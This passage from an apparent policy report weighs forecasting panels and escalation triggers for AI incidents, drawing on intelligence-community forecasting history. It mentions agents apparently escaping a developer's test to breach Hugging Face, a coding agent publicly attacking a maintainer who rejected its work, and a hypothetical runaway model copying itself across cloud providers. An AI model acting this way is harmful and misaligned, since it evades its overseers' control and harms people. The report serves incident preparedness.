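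Criterion 3 is the most useful part for early warning because it can apply before harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They modelled their alternative on WHO's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They justify escalating before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is very likely without action, and when no single party can see both the risk and the resulting damage. The second condition already requires a probability estimate, but the proposal does not say who should make it.

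The Hugging Face breach would probably have met criterion 3 once OpenAI knew the agents were its own. Whether it met the criterion between 16 and 19 July would have been less clear. The closest of the ten test cases, in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work and nobody could identify the agent's operator, was rated an "alert". A panel estimate that the Hugging Face intruder had escaped from a developer's test could have moved the breach up a tier before 20 July, if a member had thought of the possibility.

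The trial could show whether the criteria missed serious incidents, but not how often they would raise false alarms, because all ten cases were already notable. The research team also made the judgments itself. If criterion 3 covered every loss of control that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI, one company would have set off more than 80 international escalations. Governments could keep the trigger but use a panel's estimate of the likely damage to decide which cases need more than a phone call.

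Some harms are ongoing, so a trigger that fires whenever they exist would never switch off. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal level and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses. A panel could supply the normal range by forecasting each month's count. The actual count should exceed the forecast's 95% quantile by chance in only about one month in 20.

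### Why governments leave forecasts unused

The US intelligence agencies built two good sources of forecasts and then hardly used them. In 2010 they opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on their classified network. Staff traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date, and the market price served as the probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. The second source was a set of forecasting tournaments. The Good Judgment Project won them, and its forecasts were more accurate than the market's.

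A 2018 comparison found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell* (2019) disputes this, because the forecasters had volunteered and were probably better with numbers than the average analyst. Analysts writing ordinary reports are also more accountable for what they say. So the market's advantage may come partly from who took part.

Either way, the market had little influence. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of an attempt to use the tournament's forecasts in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate its training course. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's job was to develop methods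 rather than run them, and the funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons and sorted their answers under five headings. An answer could count under more than one heading.

| Reason | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
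| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The tools were hard to fit into the working day | 8% |
| People did not trust a method they could not follow | 8% |

One interviewee said of government that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Others thought that analysts feared a record of their mistakes, or that managers disliked a system that gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts equal weight.

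Another interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, that is true only when both numbers fall on the same side of the threshold for acting. An official with a 5% threshold would act at either probability, but one with a 30% threshold would act only at 40%. Asking only questions that could change a decision would probably hold an official's interest better than greater accuracy would.

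Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting, so their explanations may be biased in its favor. The blogger mwstory, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, suspects that forecasters blame bureaucracy and ignorance because it suits them, and reports hearing from many leaders who are keen on the idea. The forecasts may also have been of little use, because the tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle, which are often not the ones officials worry about.

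Later attempts have not lasted either. The University of Maryland ran INFER, a public forecasting site, from 2022 with philanthropic seed funding, and its organizers hoped to expand it to classified networks. INFER moved to RAND and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, leaving only an archive.

There are still proposals to try again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, calls for the Director of National Intelligence to start a new programme. Officials would help to write the questions, forecasts would appear in their regular briefings, and a review would check how forecasts had affected decisions. One of the two hosts it suggested, the RAND initiative, has now closed. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus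 and Gistaro, May 2026) recommends fitting forecasting into the structured techniques that analysts already use. This might make analysts more willing to use forecasts, but it would not give anyone the job of acting on them.

### Making someone answer

A network for AI incidents needs a named recipient for its alerts, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Interviewees repeatedly told Samotin and colleagues that such a programme needs a senior official who wants the forecasts and preferably controls a budget. By law, the EU's scientific panel sends its qualified alerts to the AI Office. In the US, the obvious recipient is whoever ends up running the reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is designing.

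Before an incident, the recipient should agree with the organisers on the standard questions, the thresholds and the action for each threshold. An official who has already accepted that a 30% chance justifies a shutdown will find it harder to dismiss that number during an incident.

The third requirement is that the recipient reply to each alert within, say, four hours, in two or three lines saying what they did and why. "We took no action, because the company showed us its logs" would be a good answer. Members would see from the replies that somebody reads their work, which may help to keep them on the panel. After a year the organisers could count how many alerts had changed a decision, and a government could close the network if none had.

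Recipients can be required to reply to a warning without being required to follow it. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement, and 60% said yes. Opponents feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. Replies to warnings could also become a formality, so the organisers should read them out at each drill and ask the recipient about the vague ones.

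If a minister had had to record his response to SAGE's estimate of the COVID-19 epidemic's doubling time in March 2020, he might have asked whether every SAGE member agreed with it.

### What to publish and what to keep private

Public forecasts are harder for officials to ignore and easier to share with allies, and anyone can check them later. Of the 18 interviewees who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine preferred an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one.

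Panic is probably the weakest reason to keep warnings secret. Disaster researchers have found that people rarely panic after a warning, and California publishes its earthquake estimates. A warning is more likely to harm a company. If the panel announced a 30% chance that a listed developer had lost control of a model, the developer's shares could fall sharply, even though it would probably still have control. Some customers might also stop using services they needed.

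The most serious danger is that a published forecast can reveal what investigators know. Prediction markets have already had this problem with military operations. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that Congress and the regulator of US futures markets are considering tougher rules after alleged insider bets tied to military action and classified information. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes such betting as broadcasting those secrets. A panel with access to confidential notices could reveal secrets without anyone cheating. If its published chance of finding the intruder within a day jumped from 10% to 60%, the intruder would know to move.

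Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. A public forecast that another developer will disclose a break-in might prompt that developer to disclose it, or to tidy up its records first.

A reasonable rule is to keep estimates private while an incident is open if they concern a named company, an unfixed weakness, or the progress of an investigation. The panel could publish routine forecasts, such as how many incidents developers will report next month, straight away. It could release the private estimates, with their scores, on a date set when the round closes. If the date were left open, an agency embarrassed by having ignored a warning could delay the release indefinitely.

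The organisers should also watch the law on betting. In May, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) produced an intelligence bill with a section headed "Prohibition on participation in prediction markets". A panel that scores probabilities and takes no bets is not a prediction market, but a broad definition could cover government staff who join one.

### The case for preparing capabilities instead

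The strongest objection to the whole idea comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who argue that governments should prepare for many different AI crises instead of trying to predict them. They add that thresholds can paralyse a government because people dispute where the line is or whether anyone has crossed it, as countries have in climate negotiations. The UK's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000, and either rule could easily exclude a sudden AI crisis.

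The team rated capabilities against its scenarios, then ranked them under several decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that help in the most scenarios without backfiring, and another considered only the worst cases. Bringing institutions together quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, a government could start work on both without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is. The pilot also suggested that improvising would be difficult, since nearly all the capabilities needed preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

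The record of forecasting gives this objection some support. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes a CIA-sponsored model of state failure that correctly identified 86% of outbreaks of instability between 1995 and 2004, but only 35% over the next ten years. Its accuracy fell because the causes of instability had changed, and AI changes faster than the causes of civil war do.

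A government with prepared responses still has to choose one, and estimates made during the incident can help. Mengesha and colleagues leave room for such estimates by saying that their method does not specify triggers. In an invented example, a runaway model is operating on one cloud company's computers and may have copied itself to others. Shutting down the first company's service costs $10 million but fails if there are copies elsewhere, and failure costs another $100 million. Shutting down every provider costs $50 million and always works. Shutting down only the first company's service has the lower expected cost if the chance of copies elsewhere is below 40%, so an estimate of that chance would help the government choose.

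Officials who know only that the chance of copies is usually about 30% would always choose the cheaper option, at an average cost of $40 million. Suppose a panel could distinguish two equally common kinds of incident, one with a 10% chance of copies and the other with a 50% chance. Officials would choose the small shutdown for the first kind, at an average cost of $20 million, and the large one for the second, at $50 million. The overall average would fall to $35 million, and the $5 million saving is about 20 times the $240,000 that each emergency call costs under the budget estimated earlier.

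The saving disappears if the panel has no skill. If its 10% and 50% forecasts are noise and the true chance is always 30%, officials who follow it would pay $45 million on average, $5 million more than without it. No panel has yet shown that it can distinguish higher from lower risks in an AI incident.

Even accurate estimates from the panel would not always matter. On 21 July, asking every developer to search its records would have been a small burden compared with the possible damage, and almost any plausible estimate would have justified it. Officials needed the idea of asking and the authority to do it more than they needed an estimate. A panel is most useful when the possible responses are expensive and hard to reverse, and the best one depends on something uncertain.

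Speed is less of an obstacle. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) reports that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, supplied forecasts within 12 hours during the India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran crises. It did this by breaking each conflict down into the events that would have to come first. The recap doesn't include scores for the forecasts or identify any decision they changed.

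There is also little evidence that preparing for many scenarios works. The fp21 review found good evidence for forecasting by trained people and for statistical prediction, but little for scenario exercises, whose practitioners have mostly not tried to measure their effects. Twenty years after an exercise on New Zealand's health system, participants recalled that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. But a 1998 exercise helped the US Coast Guard adapt quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Capability planning goes further than most such exercises because it produces a list of things to build.

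The objection is right about the order of spending, but a government that already has a lead agency, legal powers and a way to reach cloud companies at night can test whether the estimates help. In each drill, it could give two groups of officials the same incident and the same prepared responses, but give only one group the panel's numbers. If both groups keep choosing the same response, the network isn't worth its budget.
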